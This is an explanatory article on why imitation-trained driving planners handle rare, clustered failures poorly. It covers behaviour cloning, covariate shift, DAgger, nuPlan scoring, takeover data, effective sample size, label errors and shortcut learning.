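# Why driving planners trained by imitation overfit to rare failures, and what has been tried against it

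## How a driving planner learns by imitation

An automated vehicle has to detect what is around it, decide where to go, and steer, accelerate and brake accordingly. The planner chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds and updates them as the scene changes. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, either as driving rules or as a cost function for an optimiser to minimise. The main alternative is imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to plan from recordings of human drivers. It is popular because such networks are easy to train and usually improve with more data (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*). But human drivers rarely get into danger, so the planner has few examples to learn from in the situations where its mistakes would do the most harm.

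### What goes in and what comes out

Some planners work end to end, turning camera images or other raw sensor data into a driving plan. Others, including the planner of Cheng and colleagues, start from the output of a separate perception system. Their planner's inputs are the tracks of nearby road users over the past two seconds, the vehicle's own position and motion, the state of the traffic lights, a detailed map, the speed limits and the route.

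The planner outputs a trajectory, a list of future positions with times attached. Eight seconds is a common length. In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) trained planners that output two positions per second, so an eight-second trajectory has sixteen. A controller then converts the positions into steering and acceleration.

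Many planners produce and score several candidate trajectories, because a driver at a junction may reasonably go or wait. GC-PGP, a learned planner in the comparison by Dauner and colleagues, samples many routes through the lane network, groups the resulting trajectories into clusters and outputs the highest-ranked one. Their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, builds fifteen candidates from three lateral offsets and five target speeds, simulates each for four seconds and picks the best. Either kind of planner can fail because it produces no safe candidate or because it ranks a safe one too low.

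### The behaviour cloning loss

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Training adjusts the network until its output matches what the human did in the same situation. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DTCCL*, a study of autonomous buses, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}}\left[\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2\,\right]$$

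Here $s$ is the situation (everything the planner receives at one moment) and $a$ is the human's action in it, usually the path the human then drove. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{human}}$ is the dataset of recorded situation-action pairs. $\pi_\theta$ is the planner, or "policy", a function from situations to actions, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters, the network's weights. The double bars denote the distance between the two actions, the exponent squares it, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the dataset. Some teams, including Dauner and colleagues for several planners, make large errors count for less by using the absolute distance instead of its square.

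The formula has no term for collisions, lanes or traffic rules, so the planner learns to drive safely only from the human's example. Passing a parked van half a metre wider than the human did gets the same penalty as passing it half a metre closer, even though only the closer pass might hit the van.

### Why small errors compound

A human drives in the recordings, so the training data contains only situations that a human driver reached. When the planner drives, a slight steering error puts the car a little off the line a human would take. The next input then differs slightly from anything in the training data, so the planner's next output is a little worse and the car drifts further. This change in inputs between training and use is called covariate shift.

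Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave the problem its standard statement. Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert would reach. Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Then

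$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because a first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps, and each can cause errors at every later step. Fifteen seconds of driving at ten steps a second gives $T = 150$. At an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would add $150 \times 0.001 = 0.15$ to the expected cost, while the bound allows an increase of up to $150^2 \times 0.001 = 22.5$.

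That is a worst case. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow with the square of $T$, but in ordinary driving a planner can often recover from its mistakes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at junctions, found that on straight road most models steer a drifting car back, but inside a junction they often do not. One model's planned point two seconds ahead was outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when the model had driven the car to its position.

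The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its basic form it runs as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the dataset and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat, and keep whichever policy does best on validation.

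The training data thus include the learner's own mistakes, each with a correction. Under certain assumptions about the loss, and with enough rounds, the guarantee improves to $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy over all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. If an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If the learner brakes too late behind a stopped lorry, no expert can recover, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the bound can again grow with $T^2$.

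Ross and colleagues tried this in a kart-racing video game, with a simple linear controller that steered from a small image of the track. Training on more laps by a human expert did not make the kart fall off the track less often. The laps were all much alike, and none included a recovery. With DAgger, adding one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after fifteen. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting unstuck.

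DAgger demands a lot of work from the expert, who must label every situation the learner visits. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) points out that people label badly when they are not in control of the car, responding late and then over-correcting. It proposes that a human supervise instead and take control only when necessary. Each takeover then serves both as a sign that the car had got into a bad state and as a demonstration of how to get out of it. Vehicle fleets with safety drivers produce such takeover records in normal operation.

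DAgger is still in use. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed only 19% of the turns in a simulator and retrained 5% of its parameters. Training on ordinary driving logs raised the pass rate to 51%, and a DAgger stage in the simulator raised it to 76%. Without the situations that the model had reached by itself, the pass rate was 9 points lower.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

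An open-loop test compares the planner's output with the recorded human trajectory, without letting the planner drive. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the two trajectories over a set horizon. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation or on the road, so its errors affect the situations it meets next, which is why only a closed-loop test can expose covariate shift.

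Much of the research uses nuPlan (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, *Towards learning-based planning*, 2024), a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its closed-loop simulator has two versions. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive version, other vehicles use a simple car-following rule and brake for the car ahead.

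The two kinds of test can rank planners in opposite order. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a planner trained by imitation, with a hand-written planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and the hand-written planner 0.30. In non-reactive closed loop, the hand-written planner scored higher, 0.73 to 0.68. It also scored higher in the reactive test, but the simulated traffic there follows much the same rule, which may inflate its score. Changes to a single planner can also improve one result while worsening the other. In *Lao Siji* (2026), longer imitation training gave the lowest displacement error among related variants but also added the most scenes with a score of zero for an at-fault failure.

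*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results. Across seven methods, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between closed-loop driving score and displacement error, the distance between the planned trajectory and the human's. That correlation is far from significant, and the seven pairs of values printed in the paper give a weaker one, about −0.14. The open-loop score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks each planned trajectory for collisions, road boundaries and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight methods. Eight is a small number, and a good average ranking can hide a specific weakness. Gao and colleagues looked at turns alone and found that four models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns passed between 9% and 68% of turns in closed loop, depending on the model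 and the simulator.

Part of the disagreement arises because displacement error also penalises good driving that differs from the recording, which is a separate problem from compounding. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes this penalty. A planner that waits when the human driver took a gap in traffic has a displacement error of many metres, but it may be perfectly safe.

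### How a nuPlan-style score works

Closed-loop driving can go wrong in several ways at once, so nuPlan combines eight measures into one score per scenario. Four of them multiply the result, and four enter a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{m} \text{score}_m \times \frac{\sum_w \text{weight}_w \cdot \text{score}_w}{\sum_w \text{weight}_w}$$

The details below follow Dauner and colleagues.

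| Measure | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | 1 if none; ½ for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone; 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian |
| Drivable area | multiplier | 1 if the car stays on it, otherwise 0 |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 1 normally; ½ after more than 2 m against oncoming traffic; 0 after more than 6 m |
| Making progress | multiplier | 0 if the car makes less than 20% of the human's progress, otherwise 1 |
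| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it stays above 0.95 seconds, otherwise 0 |
| Progress along the route | weight 5 | share of the human's progress, capped at 1 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | 0 to 1, by length and severity of the violation |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

Time to collision is the time until impact if everyone keeps their present speed and heading. A car might make 90% of the human's progress, obey the speed limit and drive smoothly, but at one point come too close to the vehicle ahead. It would score $(0 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16$, or about 0.66. Clipping a traffic cone as well would halve that score, and hitting a cyclist would reduce it to zero. The 20% rule stops a planner from earning a good score by standing still.

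Higher is better for every measure in the table, including the one for collisions. Yang and colleagues' column headed "Collisions (%)" is easy to misread because it gives the score for avoiding collisions. Their best planner scores 96.48, up from 94.61 for the planner they started from. Lower is better only for raw distances such as the ADE, and nuPlan's open-loop score converts these to a scale where higher is better, with full marks at zero error and none at an average error of eight metres or more.

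Human driving scores below 100 in simulation (many papers multiply the scores by a hundred). When Cheng and colleagues replayed human drivers' recorded trajectories through the simulator, the trajectories scored 94 with non-reactive traffic and 76 with reactive traffic. The score with reactive traffic is presumably lower because a replayed human cannot respond to vehicles that no longer move as they did in the recording. Scores from different simulators are not comparable, and Yang and colleagues computed theirs on an in-house platform, with buses.

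### Overfitting, the long tail and fine-tuning

A planner overfits when it does well on its training cases but worse on new cases of the same kind. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on data from Las Vegas. Its open-loop score was 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston and 0.41 in Pittsburgh, and its non-reactive closed-loop scores in those cities were 0.57, 0.49 and 0.39. It scored lower still in Singapore, but traffic there keeps to the left, so driving there is closer to a different task than to a new case of the same one.

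The long tail is the wide variety of situations that each occur rarely, unlike lane following, which fills hours of any driving log. Yang and colleagues describe one case in which a bus overtaking a slow vehicle next to a guardrail swung so far left that it nearly struck the rail and a human had to take over. To test planners on such cases, Cheng and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios of each of fourteen types and kept the twenty of each type that it handled worst. PDM-Closed's non-reactive score fell from 90 on randomly chosen scenarios to 65 on the hard ones, and the score of their own imitation-trained planner fell from 86 to 73. Both drops are large, but the comparison favours the imitation planner because the hard scenarios were chosen for PDM-Closed's poor performance.

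Fine-tuning means training an already trained planner further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Yang and colleagues started with a planner trained on about a million samples of city driving, then trained it further on 756 cases where it had failed on real bus routes.

The obvious way to deal with the long tail is to wait for failures, save them and train on them. Yang and colleagues warn that doing so directly often leads to overfitting, and an experiment by Gao and colleagues gives some support to this warning. They pushed their car off its line at turns and trained the model on the drive back to it. Afterwards the model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data, but it passed no more turns than the control when it drove by itself. The training had corrected little beyond the deviations in the data. Failures from the road are fewer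 than simulated pushes and cluster at the same few places, so a planner trained on them may also learn to rely on incidental features of those places, or get worse elsewhere.

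## What the records of failures contain

A vehicle usually creates a failure record when the driver takes control. It saves the sensor data and the planner's output from the seconds before and after the takeover, along with what the driver did next. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each record lasts a minute, with the takeover in the middle. Discarding records with missing sensor data or broken trajectories left 11,162, compared with 756 cases in the bus study.

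### What drivers take over for

Most of these records describe problems more ordinary than near-crashes. In the raw logs of Ren and colleagues' fleet, navigation made up 35.8% of the problems, lane changes 33.5% and obstacle avoidance 22.3%. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4%. In one navigation case, the car did not follow its route into a right turn. The categories do not indicate severity, though, and some cases were dangerous. In one obstacle-avoidance case, the car left too little room for a sanitation worker walking into its path.

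Takeovers are even more mundane in privately owned cars with driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. In 60% of them, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a red light or stop sign. In many of these cases the driver wanted to do something the system does not do, so the takeover was not a failure.

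Wang and Zhou also screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 m/s for signs of danger. They could measure the time to collision in 3,662 of these, and in 142 of those (4%) it fell below two seconds during the five seconds after the takeover. The car braked harder than 5 m/s² in 85 of the 5,781 takeovers (1.5%).

Even crash records mostly describe minor events. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (Jiao, Baik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 496 crashes of automated vehicles in San Francisco between 2019 and 2024. Nearly 83% caused minor damage or none. The automation was switched off at the time in 43.8% of the crashes, so a crash report does not necessarily record something the planner did.

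When the automated system does fail, the fault may lie outside the planner. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a research car with open-source software around a 9.9 km route near Munich. There were 30 takeovers over 26 rides and 236 km, and an expert used the logs to identify the cause of each. Twelve came from perception errors, such as losing track of an object. Eight came from planning, often because the car had stopped behind a parked vehicle and found no way past. Three came from hardware and one from an error in the car's estimate of its own position. The expert found nothing wrong with the system in the other six and attributed those takeovers to an over-cautious human.

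Only eight of the thirty therefore point directly to the planner, and being stuck behind a parked van is more a nuisance than a hazard. Some of the most dangerous moments had nothing to do with planning. Twice, the software lost its connection to the vehicle while steering, and the car nearly hit the edge of the road.

### How rare the critical situations are

Some manoeuvres hardly appear even in very large datasets. *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025) reports that a million sampled nuPlan training scenarios might contain about one lane change with a lead vehicle, against about 350,000 scenarios in which the car is stationary. The wording suggests a rough order of magnitude rather than an exact count, and part of the rarity probably comes from how narrowly nuPlan defines the category. But the bus planner of Yang and colleagues learned from about a million nuPlan samples before it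 went on the road, and at that rate its training data would have contained about one example of the manoeuvre.

In *WOD-E2E*, a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual situations in general, such as roadworks, debris on the road, vehicles cutting in and difficult encounters with pedestrians. Their automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of what it found, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in three thousand.

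The low acceptance rate also makes "rare case" an unreliable label. In *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model scored clips from another company's logs for difficulty, and experts reviewed those scoring at least 5 out of 10. The experts confirmed 81.72% as long-tail scenes. That is much higher than 30%, though the two teams used different search methods and criteria. *nuReasoning* required the unusual element to change how the car drove, so a strange object on the pavement did not count. In both checks, the reviewers saw only what the software had selected, so the results can't be used to estimate how many rare scenes it missed.

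Rare scenes are not the same as failures, since a planner may drive through roadworks without trouble and then miss an ordinary right turn. Published failure rates vary enormously with the planner. The Munich car needed a takeover about every 8 km. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou, cites an American average of 47,000 km between takeovers. Collecting 756 takeovers would take about 6,000 km of driving at the Munich rate and more than 35 million km at the American one.

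Seegert and colleagues note that studies of the reports developers file with the State of California give anything from 0.0002 to 3 takeovers per mile. They add that critics have long complained about ambiguous definitions in these reports, so much of that gap may come from what counts as a takeover. Whatever the true rate, a fleet has fewer failures to learn from as its planner improves.

### Failures at the same few places

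Yang and colleagues write that planner failures on fixed bus routes often concentrate at particular places, such as busy merges and unprotected left turns, where the bus must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. This is plausible, since a bus that passes the same difficult junction many times a day can fail there repeatedly. But they publish no map of the failures and no count per site.

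Jiao and colleagues found that the San Francisco crashes they studied clustered around downtown and that 70% happened at intersections. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists five earlier studies that also identify intersections as hotspots.

These results show that failures cluster by type of place, but they are weaker evidence that failures recur at the same place. The 70 per cent of 496 crashes, about 347, could have happened at a few dozen junctions or at hundreds. A map of crash density is stronger evidence, but a dense patch may only be where the cars drive most. To tell a difficult junction from a busy one, researchers would need to divide the number of failures at each site by the number of times a vehicle passed through it.

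Repeated runs over a short route are closer to how a bus operates. Seegert and colleagues mapped their 30 takeovers and found that they tended to happen at low speed, near static objects and traffic lights, but 30 events are too few to estimate a failure rate for each junction. Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025), in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, studied a shuttle that ran for about five months on a 2.2-mile route at a university in Charlotte, North Carolina. Its operator logged the coordinates and cause of every takeover. The causes included lost positioning signals, other road users and vegetation. An overhanging branch, for example, could stop the shuttle at the same spot on every lap until someone cut it back.

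Grandhi and colleagues used these logs to study speed and found that a takeover slowed the shuttle much more on some segments of the route than on others. This does not show where takeovers were most frequent. The coordinates would allow a count of takeovers by site, but its accuracy would depend on careful logging. The public version of the data, *CASSI at UNC Charlotte Disengagement*, includes takeovers at signalised intersections that were missing from the operator's own reports. These come from separate reports on the roadside equipment and have fewer details. Without them, a count by site would be too low at signalised intersections, the kind of place where other studies find most crashes.

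Clustering also depends on how a fleet operates. Zhou and colleagues describe takeover data as scarce and often limited to single instances. Robotaxis drive all over a city, so they may fail once at each of many places, while a bus can fail many times at the same place. A hundred robotaxi records and a hundred bus records would therefore hold different amounts of information.

### What repeated cases are worth

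Statisticians have a standard way to measure this. Suppose $n$ records come from $k$ sites, with $m$ records at each, so $n = km$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance across records of some quantity, such as how hard the human braked. Let $r$ be the correlation in that quantity between two records from the same site, and assume that records from different sites are independent.

The sum of the quantity over one site then has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$. The first term comes from the records taken singly and the second from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different records, each of which adds $r\sigma^2$. Adding up the $k$ independent sites and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average over all records:

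$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)r\bigr]$$

An average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ fully independent records would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when records from the same site have nothing in common ($r = 0$) and falls to the number of sites when they are identical ($r = 1$).

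Yang and colleagues do not report how many sites their 756 cases came from, so the following example is invented. If the cases came from 20 sites, an average of 37.8 per site, and $r = 0.5$, the denominator would be $1 + 36.8 \times 0.5 = 19.4$, and the 756 cases would carry as much information as about 39 independent ones. The table shows the results for other correlations and what the operator would gain by collecting twice as many cases.

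| Invented dataset | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 756 cases at 20 sites | 162 | 39 | 22 |
| 1,512 cases at the same 20 sites | 179 | 39 | 22 |
| 1,512 cases at 40 sites | 323 | 78 | 44 |

Doubling the number of records from the same places barely increases the effective sample size unless the correlation is low. The effective sample size cannot exceed $k/r$, which is 40 in the middle column, however long the buses run. Adding records from new places increases it far more.

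Real sites would not contribute equally, which would reduce the effective sample size further. If one of the 20 junctions supplied half of the 756 cases and the others shared the rest evenly, the effective sample size at $r = 0.5$ would drop from 39 to about 8. That figure applies to a plain average in which every record has equal weight, as in the behaviour cloning loss.

The formula is only a rough guide for a planner, because it describes the average of a single quantity and a neural network estimates something much more complicated. The value of $r$ also depends on which feature of the records is measured. Every record from a junction has the same lane layout, so $r$ is 1 for road geometry, and the invented dataset contains 20 layouts however many cases it has. The behaviour of other road users varies much more from day to day, so its $r$ should be lower. The training records therefore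 contain much more variety in traffic than in road layout.

Records also cluster by driver. Wang and Zhou's 16,446 takeovers come from 364 drivers, an average of 45 each, and some drivers contributed far more than others. A driver who habitually brakes early will do so in most of their records. Wang and Zhou therefore put all of a driver's records in either the fitting set or the test set for their model of human braking. Individual frames are even less independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ren and colleagues' 11,162 records contain 4,011,830 usable frames, about 360 per takeover, so the frame count greatly overstates how many separate events the dataset contains.

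### Errors in the labels

Training on a takeover record usually assumes that the planner was wrong and that the human's driving shows what it should have done, but either assumption can be false.

Drivers often take over when nothing is wrong. Yang and colleagues write that many takeovers on their bus routes were casual interventions unrelated to the quality of the planner. In Munich, the expert judged six of thirty takeovers by trained safety drivers unnecessary. Seegert and colleagues also define an intermediate category, in which the system misbehaved briefly but would probably have recovered without help. Counting an unnecessary takeover as a failure teaches the planner to avoid acceptable behaviour, and Ren and colleagues warn that imitating such takeovers can discourage appropriate manoeuvres.

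Human reviewers can remove some of these cases, but they do not always agree. Wang and Zhou had 325 of their clips labelled a second time by people who could not see the first label. The labels sorted takeovers by situation, such as turns, lane changes and ordinary car-following. The two rounds matched in 79.4% of clips, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53. Reviewers could see these situations on video. Whether the planner would have coped without help is harder to judge, because the driver took over before anyone could see the outcome.

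Another problem is that the mistake that led to a takeover often came several seconds before it. In Ren and colleagues' right-turn case, the car should have moved into the right-hand lane well before the junction. By the time it missed the turn and the driver reacted, it was too late for the correct decision. Zhou and colleagues name this delay as one of the main reasons why training on raw takeover data does not reliably help. The frames nearest the takeover show the consequences of the mistake, and Yang and colleagues caution that frames at or after the takeover may also contain emergency manoeuvres that a planner should not copy as normal driving.

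The gap also corrupts the training target. Ren and colleagues' planner outputs a six-second trajectory, so its target is the path the car drove in the next six seconds. Four seconds before a takeover, that path is four seconds of the planner's own driving followed by two seconds of the human's correction. Behaviour cloning treats all of it as expert driving, so the planner learns to repeat its own mistake and then swerve or brake as the human did.

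The human driving after a takeover may also be a poor example, because drivers may react late. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A planner that imitates this driving learns to brake when the gap is already short.

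Time to collision keeps falling for a while even with an alert driver, because braking takes time to build up, so the 78.5% is not the share of drivers who were late. If the gap is $s$ metres and the car is closing at $c$ metres per second, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car decelerates, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than $c^2/s$. With a gap of 20 metres, that is 1.25 m/s² (gentle braking) at a closing speed of 5 m/s, and 5 m/s² (hard braking) at 10 m/s. Wang and Zhou say that the 1.2 seconds is not a reaction time, and that their data cannot show what would have happened had the assistance stayed on. The records show that danger often peaks after the takeover, but how much of that danger an earlier response would have prevented varies from case to case.

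Sometimes the human's action is right but the record lacks the reason for it. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, that vehicle was plainly visible on video but absent from the logged signals, late to appear in them or inconsistent with the video. They could not tell whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was responsible. When the vehicle is missing from the list of tracked objects a planner works from, the record shows a human braking hard on an apparently clear road. The planner can then only connect the braking with whatever else the record contains, such as the shape of the junction.

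## Why the imitation loss fails on rare, clustered cases

An invented example shows most of the problems. Human drivers cross a group of similar junctions 1,000 times. The road is clear 990 times, and they drive through at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The other ten times, all at junction J, a pedestrian steps out and they make an emergency stop. Pedestrians are just as common at junction K, but none has stepped out there in front of a recording car. A planner trained on these records can go wrong for several reasons. Some follow from simple arithmetic, while others are still largely conjecture.

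### Dilution by ordinary driving

Suppose the planner cannot tell the ten stops from the clear crossings, because the pedestrian is missing from its input. Such gaps do occur, as Wang and Zhou's takeover records showed. The planner must then output one speed $v$ for all 1,000 crossings. Its average squared error is

$$L(v) = 0.99\,(v-10)^2 + 0.01\,(v-0)^2$$

The slope of this function is $2v - 19.8$, so the error is lowest at $v = 9.9$ m/s. The ten emergency stops slow the planner by only 0.1 m/s, which is too little to help a pedestrian. With absolute instead of squared error, the best single output is the median speed, 10 m/s, so the stops have no effect.

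A planner that scores several candidate trajectories still drives through the crossing, even though it does not average them. Let $p$ be its confidence in stopping. The usual loss for such scores is $-0.99\ln(1-p) - 0.01\ln p$, which is lowest at $p = 0.01$. If the planner follows its highest-ranked candidate, it never stops. If it samples candidates in proportion to confidence, it stops at one crossing in a hundred on average, whether or not anyone is there.

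The 1% is correct given what this planner can see. A careful human who believed there was a 1% chance of a pedestrian would still slow down, because hitting someone is so much worse than losing a few seconds. The imitation loss has no term for how much worse a collision is than a delay.

The problem is milder if the pedestrian is visible in the input, because the loss is then lowest when the planner drives through clear junctions and stops for pedestrians, however rare the stops are. Rarity still affects what the planner learns when training or capacity is limited. Missing all ten stops adds $10 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$ to the total squared error, and being off by 1 m/s on every clear crossing adds 990. Correcting the ordinary speeds therefore reduces the loss about as much as learning to stop. With absolute error the totals are 100 and 990, so correcting the ordinary speeds reduces the loss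 almost ten times as much.

This arithmetic is certain, but it is less clear how much it contributes to real failures. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a camera-based planner, describes the averaging at forks in the road, where a regression loss produces a path between the lanes. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues examined how a cloned planner failed in dense simulated traffic. It hit pedestrians and vehicles and ran red lights, and in most of these cases it did not brake enough. Dilution would produce that pattern, but so would a tendency to keep to the current speed.

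### Memorising the site

Now suppose that the perception system detects the pedestrian every time, and that engineers fine-tune the planner on the ten stops alone. At least three rules fit those ten records perfectly:

| Rule the planner might learn | Error on the ten stops | J, road clear | K, pedestrian steps out | K, road clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a pedestrian who steps out | 0 | drives through | brakes | drives through |
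| Brake at J | 0 | stops | does not brake | drives through |
| Brake at every junction | 0 | stops | brakes | stops |

The loss is zero for all three, so nothing in the data favours the right one. Adding the 990 clear crossings to the training set rules out braking at every junction, but it rules out "brake at J" only if some of those crossings were at J. A bus may pass J without incident many times a day, and each pass is evidence against "brake at J", but a system that saves only takeovers discards that evidence.

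The site is also an easy cue to learn because it is the same in all ten records, while the pedestrian's position varies. Planners that take a detailed map as input can recognise J from its geometry, and those with cameras can recognise it from the buildings.

Planners remember places, at least under some conditions. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained several planners twice, once on the standard training data and once on the same data with whole districts removed. They tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The standard data often included other drives through the same places, and the reduced data never did. On NAVSIM's scale of 0 to 100, three planners with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when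 trained without those drives. A planner with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

Other details also suggest that the planners memorised places. DiffusionDrive, the planner that lost most, lost 6.9 points in places where a standard training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction, and only 0.7 elsewhere. Most of its loss came from complete failures, as the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The standard version could also draw parts of the road that no camera could see, almost as accurately as the visible parts. The gap between the two versions remained when Poh and colleagues removed map-drawing from the training, so the planners had memorised the places even without being trained to map them.

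By contrast, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, judged it unlikely that memorised locations were the main reason for the performance of DrivoR, a camera-based planner. When they removed all Pittsburgh scenes from its training data and tested it in Pittsburgh, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. A similar experiment with two towns in CARLA, a driving simulator, also showed no loss.

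Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with two other planners, which lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. They tested on recorded scenes, where remembering the place should help most, whereas Löwens and colleagues' score includes a second stage with artificial views from positions off the recorded path. In the comparison by district, however, DrivoR lost 3.4 points. It therefore seems that planners can memorise road layouts, but that the benefit depends on the planner and on how closely the test resembles the training drives.

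Another experiment by Löwens and colleagues comes closer to "brake at J". They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives through the same place. The planner could not detect current traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras. It drove more cautiously than the original, especially where dense traffic was likely. On five simulated motorway routes where another car merges from a slip road, it succeeded every time because it always slowed down before the merge.

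A rule like that works as long as the hazard appears where it usually does. When the experimenters inserted extra vehicles into a different set of scenes, the planner without cameras scored 28.1 and the original scored 53.8. The planner without cameras had to rely on location. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can learn caution tied to a place and score well with it, but not that a planner with working cameras would do the same.

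These experiments concern road layout in ordinary driving. Remembering the layout is usually harmless or even useful because the kerbs at J will be in the same place tomorrow, though the pedestrian probably won't be. None of the experiments fine-tuned a planner on failures from a single junction, so it is only a reasonable extrapolation that a planner fine-tuned on the ten stops would brake at an empty J.

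### Shortcuts and causal confusion

"Brake at J" is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without causing it. In imitation learning, relying on such cues is also known as causal confusion, a name from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They proposed finding the true causes by intervention, testing which inputs the policy should use and which it should ignore. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* that $N$ inputs allow $2^N$ combinations of inputs to use and ignore. Twenty inputs give more than a million combinations, and a camera image has far more than twenty inputs.

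Biswas and colleagues describe a typical case. An imitation-trained planner in CARLA stopped at a red light, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although its own light was still red. Opposing traffic often gets a green light at the same moment as the planner's car, so its movement is a good predictor of when to go in the training data. Biswas and colleagues also blurred parts of the camera image to see which ones affected the planner's output. For a car waiting at a red light, most of the influential regions were irrelevant, such as the base of the traffic light.

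The best-known shortcut in driving is to copy the car's own past motion, which researchers call the copycat or inertia problem. In a ten-second record of one of the stops at J, at ten frames per second, the human drives at a steady speed for eight seconds and then brakes evenly for two. A planner that repeats the car's action from the previous frame is right in every frame except the one where braking begins, which is the only frame in which it needed to detect the pedestrian.

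Imitating human drivers can also leave a car stuck. Prakash and colleagues note that human drivers who are moving slowly are usually not accelerating much. A planner that links the two too closely may slow down and never start again. To counter this, they also trained their network to estimate the car's current speed, an idea taken from *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Codevilla, Santana and colleagues. That study also found that a cloned planner's closed-loop results vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, so a single good run is weak evidence that a method works.

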